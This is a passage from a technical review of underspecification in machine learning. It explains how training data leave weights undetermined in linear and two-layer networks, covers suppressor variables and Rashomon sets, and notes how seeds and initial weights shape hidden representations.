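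Later studies have found the same contrast in other settings. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six runs of a speech recognizer differed by at most 0.04 points in word error rate on the familiar kind of recording and by 8.57 points on another collection. For a larger model with three seeds, the differences were 0.06 and 2.66 points. Leftover random weights can't explain this spread, though, because all the runs started from the same weights. The seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

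The contrast extends to properties other than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies how often one can prove that small changes to an input won't alter a network's answer. Across ten seeds, that measure had a standard deviation of 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for ImageNet accuracy in earlier work. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds seed variance to the statistical test of whether one medical imaging model outperforms another, which raises the evidence needed.

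*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports the largest of the recent replications. Yang and Park trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. The models differed only in their initial weights and data order, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then taught each model to compute angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all inside the Americas or all outside. On examples that mixed the two regions, the models' best accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Median accuracy on unmixed examples was 0.89, but a model's accuracy on these poorly predicted whether it would generalize to mixed ones.

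In one variant, no pretraining statement related an American city to any other. The data then barely constrained how the two halves of the map fit together, much as the items with both words leave w1 − w2 undetermined. In a linear model, training on the missing relations afterwards would determine the fit. Yang and Park gave their network this later training, but its accuracy on mixed examples stayed at 0.11, no better than that of the models that had failed to generalize. A gap in a network's early training data can therefore have effects that later data don't repair, which doesn't happen in a one-layer linear model trained to convergence.

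### Language models with almost equal test loss

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues argue in *Position* (2024) that test loss can't determine how a language model behaves, even with unlimited data. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word after every possible beginning of a text, but the test loss averages only over texts that occur. If a beginning never occurs, two models can differ by any amount in their predictions after it and still have the same loss.

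The experiment used small transformers, the usual kind of language model, trained on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A prompt such as "abaa" can't begin such a string, but its completion can still be checked for equal numbers of a's and b's. Two further groups of models received additional training on completions of such prompts, with unequal counts of a's and b's for one group and equal counts for the other.

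| Training | Validation loss | Equal counts after impossible prompts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Plus completions with unequal counts | 0.0223 | 0% | 0–0% |
| Plus completions with equal counts | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

For a lookup table, this is the same as the linear case. If a linear model has one feature for each possible prompt, a prompt that never occurs has a column of zeros, so its weight keeps its initial value. The additional training also has a linear counterpart. Adding a "Hong"-only item with a target of 5 moves the weights to (5, −4), and the error on items with both words is still zero.

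A transformer uses the same weights for all prompts, so it isn't a lookup table. Training on well-formed strings changed what the models did with malformed ones. Before training, the models never produced equal counts after an impossible prompt, so the 43.7% can't be left over from the initial weights. Training also changes a linear model's prediction when an input lies partly in the row space, by exactly x_R·X⁺y − x_R·w₀. No such formula is available for the transformer. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the result to inductive biases, meaning the preferences built into the architecture and the training method.

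Reizinger and colleagues extend the argument to prompts that are very rare instead of absent. Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Within a simplified mathematical model of text, the researchers start from a language model with this ability and construct another without it, whose predictions can be made arbitrarily close to the first model's on average over all text. The second model ranks the first model's second most likely answer highest, but only after long lists of examples, which become exponentially rarer as they grow. This resembles a direction with a tiny singular value, along which a large change in the weights hardly raises the error. The proof establishes that the second model exists, but not whether training would ever arrive at it.

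Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five training runs, each with a different random seed, for each of several language models with 14 million to 410 million weights. By the end of training, the runs' predictions agreed fairly well on frequent words but agreed less on infrequent words than they had before training began.

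That last result differs from the linear case because training itself created disagreement between seeds in these language models. In a linear model with squared error and small steps, training shrinks the differences between seeds along the directions that the data determine and does not change them along other directions, so the variance of any prediction across seeds can only fall or stay the same.

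### Do small initial weights make the problem harmless?

An engineer could answer much of this by starting the weights close to zero. The standard deviation between seeds is s times the length of x_N, so s = 0.01 cuts it from 0.71 to 0.007 for a "Hong"-only item, and a zero start removes it. For a linear model with a single stage of training, this is a good answer. It also helps accuracy. If the right prediction is t and a zero start gives d, the expected squared error over seeds is

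(d − t)² + s² × squared length of x_N,

and a smaller s can only lower it.

How small the initial weights need to be depends on the input. If an item has 10,000 features that never occurred in training, each equal to 1, its null-space part has length at least 100, so s = 0.01 gives its prediction a standard deviation of at least 1. Choosing small initial weights also doesn't help in a second stage of training, which starts from whatever weights the first stage produced.

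Starting the trained weights at zero does not remove the seed's influence when the features are random. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network with a fixed random inner layer and an outer layer trained from zero, which gives the minimum-norm solution. In the limit of very large networks, two networks with different seeds have the same error on ordinary data. But a small shift of the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, roughly triples that error and hardly affects the other network's.

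Even when small weights make all seeds agree, the first term of the error, (d − t)², does not change. If "Hong" without "Kong" is a surname and the right answer is 0, every seed's prediction of 0.5 is wrong. That 0.5 is a default that follows from the starting point and the training rule, and no training item constrains it.

The default also depends on how the engineer encodes the features. Suppose the engineer replaces the second feature with "Hong" minus "Kong". The new pair carries the same information as the old one. This difference is 0 in every training item, so if both weights start at 0, the weight of the difference stays at 0 and the weight of "Hong" goes to 1. The model now predicts 1 for an item with only "Hong" and 0 for an item with only "Kong", where the earlier model predicted 0.5 for both.

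## What can be read from the weights of a linear model?

The two models trained on an item with both "Hong" and "Kong" ended with weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, −1.5). The data fix only the sum of the weights, which is 1 in both models, and so don't show whether "Kong" counts for or against the outcome. Someone who read the weights one at a time would conclude from the first model that "Kong" counts for the outcome, and from the second that it counts against it.

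### What is safe to report

A combination of weights c·w is safe to report when c lies in the row space. Examples are the sum w1 + w2 for the two words and the difference between the two treatments' effects in the experiment.

When two features always move together, it is usually best to report their joint effect. If the second feature is always twice the first, their joint effect is w1 + 2w2, the change in the prediction when the first rises by one and the second by two. Even a joint effect can be undetermined. For example, if the features mark whether two words are present and every training item contains both, no one can separate the words' joint effect from the baseline.

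Predictions on inputs in the row space can also be interpreted safely. An item with only "Hong" is outside the row space, so the two models' predictions for it, 0.5 and 2.5, describe the models but are not evidence about news items.

Anyone who has the training inputs can also remove the undetermined part of a finished model's weights by replacing w with X⁺Xw. This turns (2.5, −1.5) into (0.5, 0.5). The data determine each new entry, but the entries now have a different meaning. The one in the "Hong" position is half the sum of the two original weights.

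### What a determined weight measures

Even when the data determine a weight in least squares, it measures only the relation between the target and the part of the feature that the other features can't linearly predict. It can therefore mislead a reader who takes it for the feature's overall relation to the target. Udny Yule published an early form of this result, the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, in 1907. Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh proved it for time trends in 1933, and Michael Lovell extended it to any set of features in 1963.

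To apply it to feature j, predict that feature's column xⱼ from all the other columns by least squares, and keep the prediction errors rⱼ. Then

**wⱼ = rⱼ·y / rⱼ·rⱼ**

The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum, the model's errors y − Xw are at right angles to every column of X. They are also at right angles to rⱼ, because rⱼ is a combination of those columns, so rⱼ·y = rⱼ·Xw. Since rⱼ is at right angles to every column except xⱼ, rⱼ·Xw = wⱼ(rⱼ·xⱼ). And rⱼ·xⱼ = rⱼ·rⱼ, so rⱼ·y = wⱼ(rⱼ·rⱼ).

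If the other features reproduce feature j exactly, rⱼ is zero and the formula gives 0/0, so the weight is undetermined. The theorem therefore covers both determined and undetermined weights.

Four invented houses show how far a determined weight can be from what a reader might expect:

| Floor area (m²) | Rooms | Price (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 50 |
| 60 | 3 | 45 |
| 120 | 4 | 100 |
| 120 | 5 | 95 |

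A model with a baseline and both features fits these prices exactly, with a weight of 1 per square metre and −5 per room. A model with a baseline and only the number of rooms has a weight of +19 per room. The data determine all of these weights, and neither model contains a mistake. The room weights differ because houses with more rooms cost more overall, but of two houses with the same floor area, the one with more rooms costs less. In the theorem's terms, floor area predicts 2.5 rooms for the small houses and 4.5 for the large ones, so the unshared part of each house's room count is −0.5 or +0.5, and the weight of −5 compares houses within each size.

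A list of weights doesn't show that the −5 for rooms reflects a comparison in the data while the −1.5 for "Kong" does not. The −5 describes the four houses correctly once the reader knows which comparison it reflects. But an owner can't conclude from it that adding a wall would lower the price, because houses with more rooms may differ in ways the table omits.

### Weights that cancel noise

A feature can get a large weight even when it is unrelated to the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example from brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel measures a signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x1 = s + d. A second channel measures only the disturbance, x2 = d. The difference x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). If s and d vary independently,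 the data determine both weights. The second channel's weight serves only to subtract the disturbance. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, because it extracts the signal. They contrast it with a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a model with a single output ŝ = w·x, the pattern is

**a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)**

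where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features. Entry j is the covariance of feature j with the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. In the example, Σₓw is (Var(s), 0), so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first channel only. For several outputs, with one weight vector per column of W, the formula becomes A = ΣₓWΣŝ⁻¹, where Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs.

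A channel that carries only noise can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ in the average of the first channel but not the second. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding the second channel cancels some of the noise in the first. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, yet its pattern is again (1, 0). The second channel alone has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

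Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels, a weak signal and a strong disturbance. The weights of a logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation rose to 0.65 with an absolute-value penalty on the weights and to 0.76 with a squared penalty. The patterns computed from the same models had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern.

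Patterns are also unaffected when the training data leave the weights undetermined, because they depend on the weights only through the training predictions. If the training set also includes items with neither word, both models of the running example have the pattern (1, 1). Haufe and colleagues point out that solving the formula for W recovers the weights from the patterns, but this requires an invertible covariance matrix, which exactly dependent features don't have.

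However, a pattern and a weight measure different things. For least squares with one target, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the target, which can be computed without training a model. It therefore describes the data and shows little about how the model reaches its output. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that only features statistically related to the target should count as important. That seems right for a surgeon who must decide where a brain function is located. But an engineer building a device that reads brain signals would want to keep the second channel, because dropping it would cut the correlation from 0.92 to 0.83.

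Many standard explanation methods have the same problem. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), gradient-based scores and two related methods return the weight vector when the model is linear, so they assign importance to suppressors. For the second model of the running example, they would return −1.5 for "Kong". Another common method shuffles a feature's values across examples and measures how much accuracy drops. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) finds that this method can also assign importance to suppressors, while the pattern assigns them none.

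Signs must be interpreted carefully even in patterns. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the formula to magnetic recordings of brain activity but uses only the absolute values, because penalties, class labelling and correlations between sources can all affect the sign.

### The set of almost equally good models

With nearly dependent features, knowing whether a weight is determined is less useful than knowing how far it can move before the fit becomes noticeably worse. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) study the Rashomon set, which contains all models in a class whose error is at most ε above that of a reference model. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently.

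For a linear model with squared error, this set has a simple shape. Let the reference be a least-squares solution ŵ. Its errors are at right angles to every column of X, so by Pythagoras the training error at any other w is the error at ŵ plus the squared length of X(w − ŵ). The set therefore contains all w with

**(w − ŵ)ᵀXᵀX(w − ŵ) ≤ ε**

The weights whose total squared error on the training data is within ε of the minimum form an ellipsoid centred on ŵ. Along a direction with singular value σ, it extends √ε/σ each way. It is therefore long in directions that the data constrain poorly, where σ is small, and unbounded in null-space directions, where σ is zero.

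To find the range of one weight, move wⱼ by an amount δ and let all the other weights adjust so that the fit suffers as little as possible. The others can compensate for everything except the unshared part of the feature, so the predictions change by δrⱼ and the error rises by δ² times the squared length of rⱼ. Setting this equal to ε gives

**range of wⱼ = ŵⱼ ± √ε / length of rⱼ**

The vector rⱼ is the residual from regressing feature j on the other features, as in the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem. If the other features almost reproduce feature j, rⱼ is short and the range for its weight is wide. If they reproduce it exactly, the range is the whole number line. For any combination c·w with c in the row space of X, the half-width of the range is the square root of ε × cᵀ(XᵀX)⁺c.

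In the set of 100 news items, suppose the 99 with both words have an average target of 1, and the one with only "Hong" has a target of 0. If the noise is typically 0.1 in size, the lowest possible training error is about 1, so ε = 0.1 allows models with training error up to about 10% higher.

| Quantity | 99 items with both words | The same, plus one item with only "Hong" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "Hong" | any number | −0.32 to 0.32 |
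| Weight of "Kong" | any number | 0.68 to 1.32 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.97 to 1.03 | 0.97 to 1.03 |

The analyst chooses ε. Fisher and colleagues note that a particular value reproduces a standard likelihood-based confidence interval. With known Gaussian noise, that value is 3.84 times the noise variance for 95% confidence, which here narrows the range for "Hong" to about ±0.20.

A penalty can narrow the range more than the data warrant. *ElliCE* (2026) shows that for squared error with a squared penalty of strength λ, the set is the same ellipsoid with XᵀX + λI in place of XᵀX. Every axis is finite, including those along the null space, where the half-length is √(ε/λ). For the 99 items with both words and ε = 0.1, a penalty of 0.01 gives "Hong" a range of −1.74 to 2.74, while a penalty of 1 gives 0.27 to 0.72. An analyst could take the second range as proof that "Hong" has a positive weight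 in every good model, but the lower limit is above zero only because of the penalty.

### Ranges of importance

The size of a weight depends on the feature's units, so analysts often measure a feature's importance by its effect on accuracy instead. Fisher and colleagues define a model's reliance on a feature as its expected error after shuffling that feature's values across examples, divided by its expected error before shuffling. A reliance of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the expected error.

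Suppose half of the news items contain both "Hong" and "Kong" and half contain neither, and the targets are 1 and 0 respectively, plus noise with variance 0.01. For any two weights that add up to 1, the formula for linear models gives a reliance on "Hong" of 1 + 50w1², where w1 is the weight on "Hong".

| Weights | Shuffling "Hong" | Shuffling "Kong" | Shuffling both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 13.5 | 13.5 | 51 |
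| (1, 0) | 51 | 1 | 51 |
| (2.5, −1.5) | 313.5 | 113.5 | 51 |

Shuffling a single word creates items with "Hong" and no "Kong", which point partly into the null space, so the result depends on the undetermined part of the weights. Shuffling the pair together creates only items with both words or neither, so the result is the same for every model. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which shuffles a feature only among examples that match on the other features. For "Hong", this measure equals 1 in every model, because items that match on "Kong" also match on "Hong". That is correct, since "Hong" adds no information once "Kong" is known, but used alone, the measure would make both words look useless.

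One proposal is to report the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among near-optimal models. For one of two identical features, this range starts at 1, which means no reliance, and has no upper limit unless the analyst restricts the weights.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, but the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, were public. The researchers trained models to predict these scores, using weighted sums of similarities to 500 of the defendants, and accepted models with up to about 10% more error than their reference model. Across the accepted models, shuffling race and sex multiplied the error by 1.00 to 1.56, while shuffling age, the number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony multiplied it by 1.77 to 3.61.

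So every near-optimal model in this class relied on the second group of features, which could not have been shown by examining a single model. Extending the result to COMPAS itself requires assuming that some near-optimal model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. The upper limit of 3.61 was also the highest for any model in the class, accurate or not, because the class limited the size of the weights. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that COMPAS could therefore rely on these features more heavily than that. They add that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race, so a model that relies little on recorded race may still rely on race indirectly.

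Recent work has mostly moved on to other kinds of model. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks features by importance using the single best decision tree and compares the ranking with one based on 10,000 near-optimal trees. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau ranged from −0.22 to 0.71 across seven data sets. When the best 100 trees replaced the single best, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.93, so a fairly small sample of good models may be enough to approximate the ranking from the larger set.

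The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) collects near-optimal models from several classes and plots every model's feature importance values as a cloud of points. On one task, all the models in this mixed set agreed, while a set of only decision trees gave some features negative importance. The tree set included models that predicted worse than a constant prediction would.

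A feature's range of importance across near-optimal models doesn't account for features that are missing from the data. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) show this in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, using data on whether 10,459 people repaid a line of credit. One feature, the share of a person's accounts that carry a balance, looked important when it was the only one in the model. Once they added others, its range included zero. A risk score from an outside agency stayed important in every near-optimal model. They then widened the set of models to allow for unmeasured features such as income. Their best model was right 71% of the time, and lowering the cutoff to 68% was enough to include some models that didn't use the agency's score at all.

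### Should one solution be the standard reading?

Analysts could avoid most of these ranges by agreeing to always read the same solution. The minimum-norm solution X⁺y is the obvious candidate, because every data set has exactly one. Different seeds would no longer lead to different readings, and two teams could compare their models directly. This solution works well as a label for the whole family of equally good models.

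Reading the minimum-norm weights one at a time can give a misleading picture of each feature's effect. Suppose a word with a total effect of 0.9 occupies two identical columns, and another word with an effect of 0.6 occupies one. The minimum-norm weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.6, so ranking the columns by weight puts the weaker word first. Removing the duplicate column would reverse the order without changing the information in the data.

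The data don't always determine even the signs of the weights. Suppose the earlier inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have targets of 1 and 0. The minimum-norm solution is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), in which the second feature seems to count against the outcome. But (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, −1) also fit perfectly, and their second weights are zero and positive.

The sparsest solution, the one with the fewest non-zero weights, is also appealing, because it gives the shortest explanation. In the last example, (1, 0, 0) is the single sparsest solution, but in the running example (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie. An analyst could break the tie by always keeping the word that comes first in the alphabet. Everyone who used this rule would report a weight of 1 for "Hong" and 0 for "Kong", but nobody would accept this repeatable result as evidence that "Hong" matters more.

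With real data, small chance variations in the sample break such ties, which makes the choice look less arbitrary than it is. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) tests a method for finding sparse logistic models on artificial data with 1,000 features, many strongly correlated. Feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600. Only a pool of 1,000 near-optimal models revealed that the two had similar importance and were nearly interchangeable.

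Sparsity doesn't help with suppressors either. Haufe and colleagues point out that a filter with few non-zero weights can extract a signal present in many channels, and that a filter with many non-zero weights can extract a signal present in only one. In their simulations, the misleading weights in a region without signal were highly stable across the 100 data sets, and a statistical test would have found them significant. The weights were stable because they cancelled a real disturbance, so their stability wasn't evidence that the region contained the signal.

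Repeatability shows even less about undetermined weights. If the true weights of "Hong" and "Kong" are (1, 0), the training targets are the same as they would be for (0, 1) or (3, −2), and the minimum-norm rule returns (0.5, 0.5) in all three cases. A result can be evidence about a weight only if a different weight would have made that result less likely. The minimum-norm result is the same whatever the difference between the two weights is, so repeating the training provides no evidence about that difference.

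A standard solution can still be right when outside knowledge supports the preference behind it. If a geneticist has good reason to think that only a few variants affect a trait, and the candidates include no near-duplicates, the sparsest solution may well recover the right ones. The conclusion then depends on both the data and the assumption, and a report should state both. Some ambiguities remain even when the assumption is correct. For example, an analyst who knows that exactly one of the two words matters still can't tell from these data which one.

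## What changes when a linear model has a hidden layer?

Kumar and colleagues studied fine-tuning in a linear network with two layers, whose matrices we can call W1 and W2. The hidden representation of an input x is W1x, with one number per hidden unit, and the prediction is W2W1x. The product W2W1 is a single matrix of weights on the features, so each output is still a weighted sum of them. Unless the hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the network can represent the same functions as a one-layer model.

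Everything said so far about what the data determine still applies to the product W2W1, but the two matrices have an extra freedom. For any invertible matrix Q with one row and one column per hidden unit, replacing W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ gives the product W2Q⁻¹QW1 = W2W1, so no prediction changes. With 1,000 hidden units, Q has a million entries. As with the free direction in softmax, no training input can remove this freedom.

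The smallest case has one feature x, one hidden unit and one output, so the prediction is b·a·x, where a is the first weight and b is the second. Fitting a training example with x = 1 and a target of 1 requires a·b = 1, which is true of the pairs (a, b) = (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−10, −0.1). So neither the size nor the sign of a alone shows how the feature affects the prediction.

### What training conserves

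As in a one-layer model, the initial weights decide which of the equally good solutions training reaches. The derivation is simplest for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let G be the gradient of the training error with respect to the product W2W1. By the chain rule, the two matrices change at the rates

dW1/dt = −W2ᵀG and dW2/dt = −GW1ᵀ.

The product rule then gives the rates of change of two square matrices:

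- W1W1ᵀ changes at the rate −W2ᵀGW1ᵀ − W1GᵀW2.
- W2ᵀW2 changes at the rate −W1GᵀW2 − W2ᵀGW1ᵀ.

These rates are equal, which proves the result:

**W1W1ᵀ − W2ᵀW2 keeps its initial value throughout training.**

*Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021) calls this difference the imbalance and applies it to the part of W1 that lies in the row space. The proof holds for any differentiable loss and any data.

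In the smallest case, the imbalance is the single number d = a² − b². Together with a·b = 1, it determines the end point up to sign, because a² must equal (d + √(d² + 4))/2.

| Start (a, b) | a² − b² | End (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0 | (−1, −1) |
| (2, 0) | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) |
| (0, 2) | −4 | (0.49, 2.06) |

All four networks make the same predictions.

The starting weights also affect the speed of training. Min and colleagues show that, in this case, the squared error shrinks at a relative rate of 2(a² + b²). The initial rate is 0.04 from (0.1, 0.1) and 8 from (2, 0), which is two hundred times as fast. At (0, 0) the gradient is zero, so training never begins. An engineer therefore can't get the minimum-norm solution by starting every weight at zero, which works in a one-layer model. One of the two layers can still start at zero.

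The imbalance a² − b² is only approximately constant when steps have a finite size η, because each step multiplies it by 1 − η²e², where e is the current prediction error. With a step size of 0.1, the run from (2, 0) ends at (2.04, 0.49) instead of (2.06, 0.49). Weight decay has a much larger effect because it shrinks the imbalance towards zero for as long as training continues. With a decay of 0.01, the run from (2, 0) eventually reaches about (0.995, 0.995).

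### Inputs that the training data don't cover

As in the fine-tuning example, training leaves the hidden representation of a null-space direction unchanged but can still change the prediction for it, because W2 changes. When training has converged to a best fit, Min and colleagues show that

**final product = minimum-norm solution + final W2 × initial W1 × projection onto the null space**

where the projection keeps only the null-space part of an input. In a one-layer model, the second term would be the undetermined part of the initial weights. Here, it combines initial weights that training never changed with a second layer that training did change.

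For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit and two features: a word that occurs in every training item, and "Ulaanbaatar", which occurs in none. The target is always 1, and all three weights start at 0.1, so the network's overall weight on "Ulaanbaatar" is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Training raises the common word's first-layer weight and the second-layer weight to 1. The first-layer weight on "Ulaanbaatar" stays at 0.1, but its overall weight rises to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, ten times what it was.

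The overall weight can even start at zero and become non-zero. If the second-layer weight starts at 0 and the common word's weight at 2, the overall weight of "Ulaanbaatar" rises from 0 to 0.049. So starting with an overall weight of zero doesn't guarantee the minimum-norm solution. Min and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which is that the hidden representations of null-space directions are initially at right angles both to the rows of W2 and to the hidden representations of row-space directions. The second requirement matters because the changes in W2 during training are combinations of the training inputs' hidden representations.

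Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, so a wide hidden layer comes close to meeting both parts by chance. If the initial weights have variance 1/k, where k is the number of hidden units, then for large enough k the trained product is very likely within C/√k of the minimum-norm solution, where C is a constant that depends on the data.

*Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (Chatterji and Long, 2023) extends the split to linear networks of any depth that have more features than training examples and fit those examples perfectly. The part of the product of the weight matrices in the row space equals the minimum-norm solution, so extra layers don't change the harm done by fitting noisy targets. The remaining part depends on the initial weights and on how quickly training converges.

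In their simulations with three-layer linear networks and 100 examples, the learned solution was close to the minimum-norm solution when the initial weights of either the first or the last layer were close to zero. Larger initial weights led to larger errors on new data. The researchers repeated the test with ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Larger initial weights in the first layer again increased the error, but larger ones in the last layer had no significant effect, so the linear result only partly applies to ReLU networks.

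### Relevant, irrelevant and unobserved directions

Even when the data determine every weight of the product, they may say almost nothing about the hidden layer. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived formulas for all the pairs W1 and W2 that minimise the squared training error. They divide the input directions into three kinds:

- **Relevant** directions occur in the training data and affect the minimum-norm solution's predictions.
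- **Irrelevant** directions occur in the training data but don't affect those predictions.
- **Unobserved** directions are the null space.

In a one-layer model, the data fix the weight along an irrelevant direction at zero. The hidden layer of a two-layer network can represent such a direction as strongly as a relevant one if W2 cancels its effect on the output.

Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0), with a target of 1, and (0, 1), with a target of 0. The data determine both overall weights, which are 1 and 0. The first feature is relevant, the second is irrelevant, and nothing is unobserved. Here are three networks with two hidden units that fit:

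| Network | Hidden units | Output | Hidden representation of (1, 0) | Hidden representation of (0, 1) | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 and 0 | first unit | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | x1 + x2 and x2 | first minus second | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| C | x1 − x2 and x2 | first plus second | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The three networks make the same prediction for every possible input, but the hidden representations of the two training inputs are similar in network B and opposed in network C.

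A table of such dot products for all pairs of inputs is called a representational similarity matrix. Neuroscientists use it to compare brains with each other and with artificial networks, because it doesn't require matching individual neurons. Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes of solution and work out, for each class, whether the data determine this matrix.

| Class of solution | What it minimises besides the training error | Do the data determine the hidden similarities? |
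|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | no |
| Least-squares | size of the product W2W1 | no |
| Minimum representation norm | size of the hidden representations plus size of W2 | yes |
| Minimum weight norm | size of W1 plus size of W2 | yes |

Size here means the sum of squared entries. The second class contains the networks whose weight matrices multiply to give the minimum-norm solution. Its name is confusing, because all four classes minimise the squared error.

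Braun and colleagues call the representations task-agnostic in the first two classes, where the hidden similarities depend on an arbitrary choice of weights, and task-specific in the other two. In the minimum-representation-norm class, the similarities depend only on the fitted outputs, and their matrix is the square root of the matrix of dot products between those outputs. In the minimum-weight-norm class, the similarities also depend on how similar the inputs are. These two classes have the same similarities if the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable.

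Even in the task-specific classes, the data determine the hidden representations only up to a rotation or reflection. The similarities between the representations of different inputs are therefore meaningful, but the activity of a single hidden unit is arbitrary.

Braun and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which a network learns facts about 16 items arranged in a hierarchy. A pea, for example, is a living thing, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal. The inputs are random vectors, so any resemblance between related items has to come from the targets. In a minimum-representation-norm network, items that are closer in the hierarchy have more similar hidden representations. They also found a network that solves the task equally well but whose hidden representations form a picture of an elephant when plotted.

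Their analysis covers all solutions, however training might reach them. Gradient flow conserves the imbalance between W1W1ᵀ and W2ᵀW2, so the initial weights indicate which solutions to expect. In a minimum-weight-norm network, this imbalance is zero. Very small random initial weights have an imbalance close to zero and almost no weight along unobserved directions, so if training reaches a best fit, the network ends close to the minimum-weight-norm class. In the smallest case, the balanced solution (1, 1) has a total squared weight of 2, compared with 4.47 for (2.06, 0.49). Weak weight decay favours the same class because it penalises this total. A network with large initial weights and no weight decay can end far from that class.

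### Comparing two networks by their hidden layers

To test whether two networks, or a network and a brain, process information in the same way, researchers often use linear predictivity, which uses linear regression to predict one system's hidden activity from the other's. Braun and colleagues applied this test to pairs of small networks while moving the networks' weights at random among equally good solutions. Some pairs computed the same function and others computed different ones.

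Pairs with the same function scored slightly higher on average, but the class of solution mattered much more. For networks with different functions, predictions were best when the source was a least-squares network and worst when it was a minimum-weight-norm network. The example above shows why. Network B's hidden units contain both features, so a regression on them can predict the hidden activity of any other linear network, even one trained on an unrelated target. Network A's hidden units contain only the first feature, so a regression on them can't predict network B's hidden activity, even though the two networks compute the same function.

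Another test, representational similarity analysis, correlates the two systems' similarity matrices. During the random movement, the correlation stayed constant for task-specific networks but fluctuated unpredictably for task-agnostic ones, even when the function stayed the same. The correlation between a minimum-representation-norm network and a minimum-weight-norm network with the same function wasn't perfect, because the two classes have different similarity matrices. A high or low score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing each network's class.

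Because of the random movement, a linear decoder fitted to hidden activity at the start soon failed, although the network's output never changed. Braun and colleagues suggest that the slow drift of neural activity seen in many animals need not mean that the underlying function has changed.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This seems to contradict Braun and colleagues, but the definitions differ. The 2026 paper calls two representations functionally similar for a task if they share the usable information about it, and representationally similar if they share the usable information for reconstructing the whole input. If two hidden layers match in everything needed to reconstruct the input, they also match for any task derived from the input. These definitions concern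 what a decoder could extract from a hidden layer. Braun and colleagues study what the network's own second layer does with it, and two networks with identical hidden layers can have different second layers.

### Which kinds of noise favour task-specific representations

If so many hidden representations work equally well, it is puzzling that trained networks and brains often have ones that reflect the structure of the task. Braun and colleagues tested three possible advantages of such representations.

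You can't tell which hidden representation a linear network has learned from its accuracy on new data. Accuracy depends only on the product W2W1, and many hidden representations can give the same product.

Requiring robustness to input noise fails to determine the hidden representation for the same reason. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every feature raises the expected squared error by σ² times the size of the product. The best solutions are therefore the least-squares solutions, whose hidden representations can still be task-agnostic. Networks A, B and C are equally sensitive to input noise.

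Noise in the weights is different. A small random change in W2 alters the prediction in proportion to the length of the hidden representation, while a change in W1 alters it in proportion to the size of W2 and the length of the input. If the noise levels are scaled so that both effects count equally, the expected error is lowest when

size of the hidden representations + size of W2

is as small as possible. This is the definition of the minimum-representation-norm class, so robustness to noise in the weights selects task-specific representations. The sum is 2 for network A and 5 for networks B and C. It can be far larger. A network with hidden units x1 + x2 and 0.1·x2 needs second-layer weights of 1 and −10 to cancel the irrelevant feature, which brings the sum to about 103.

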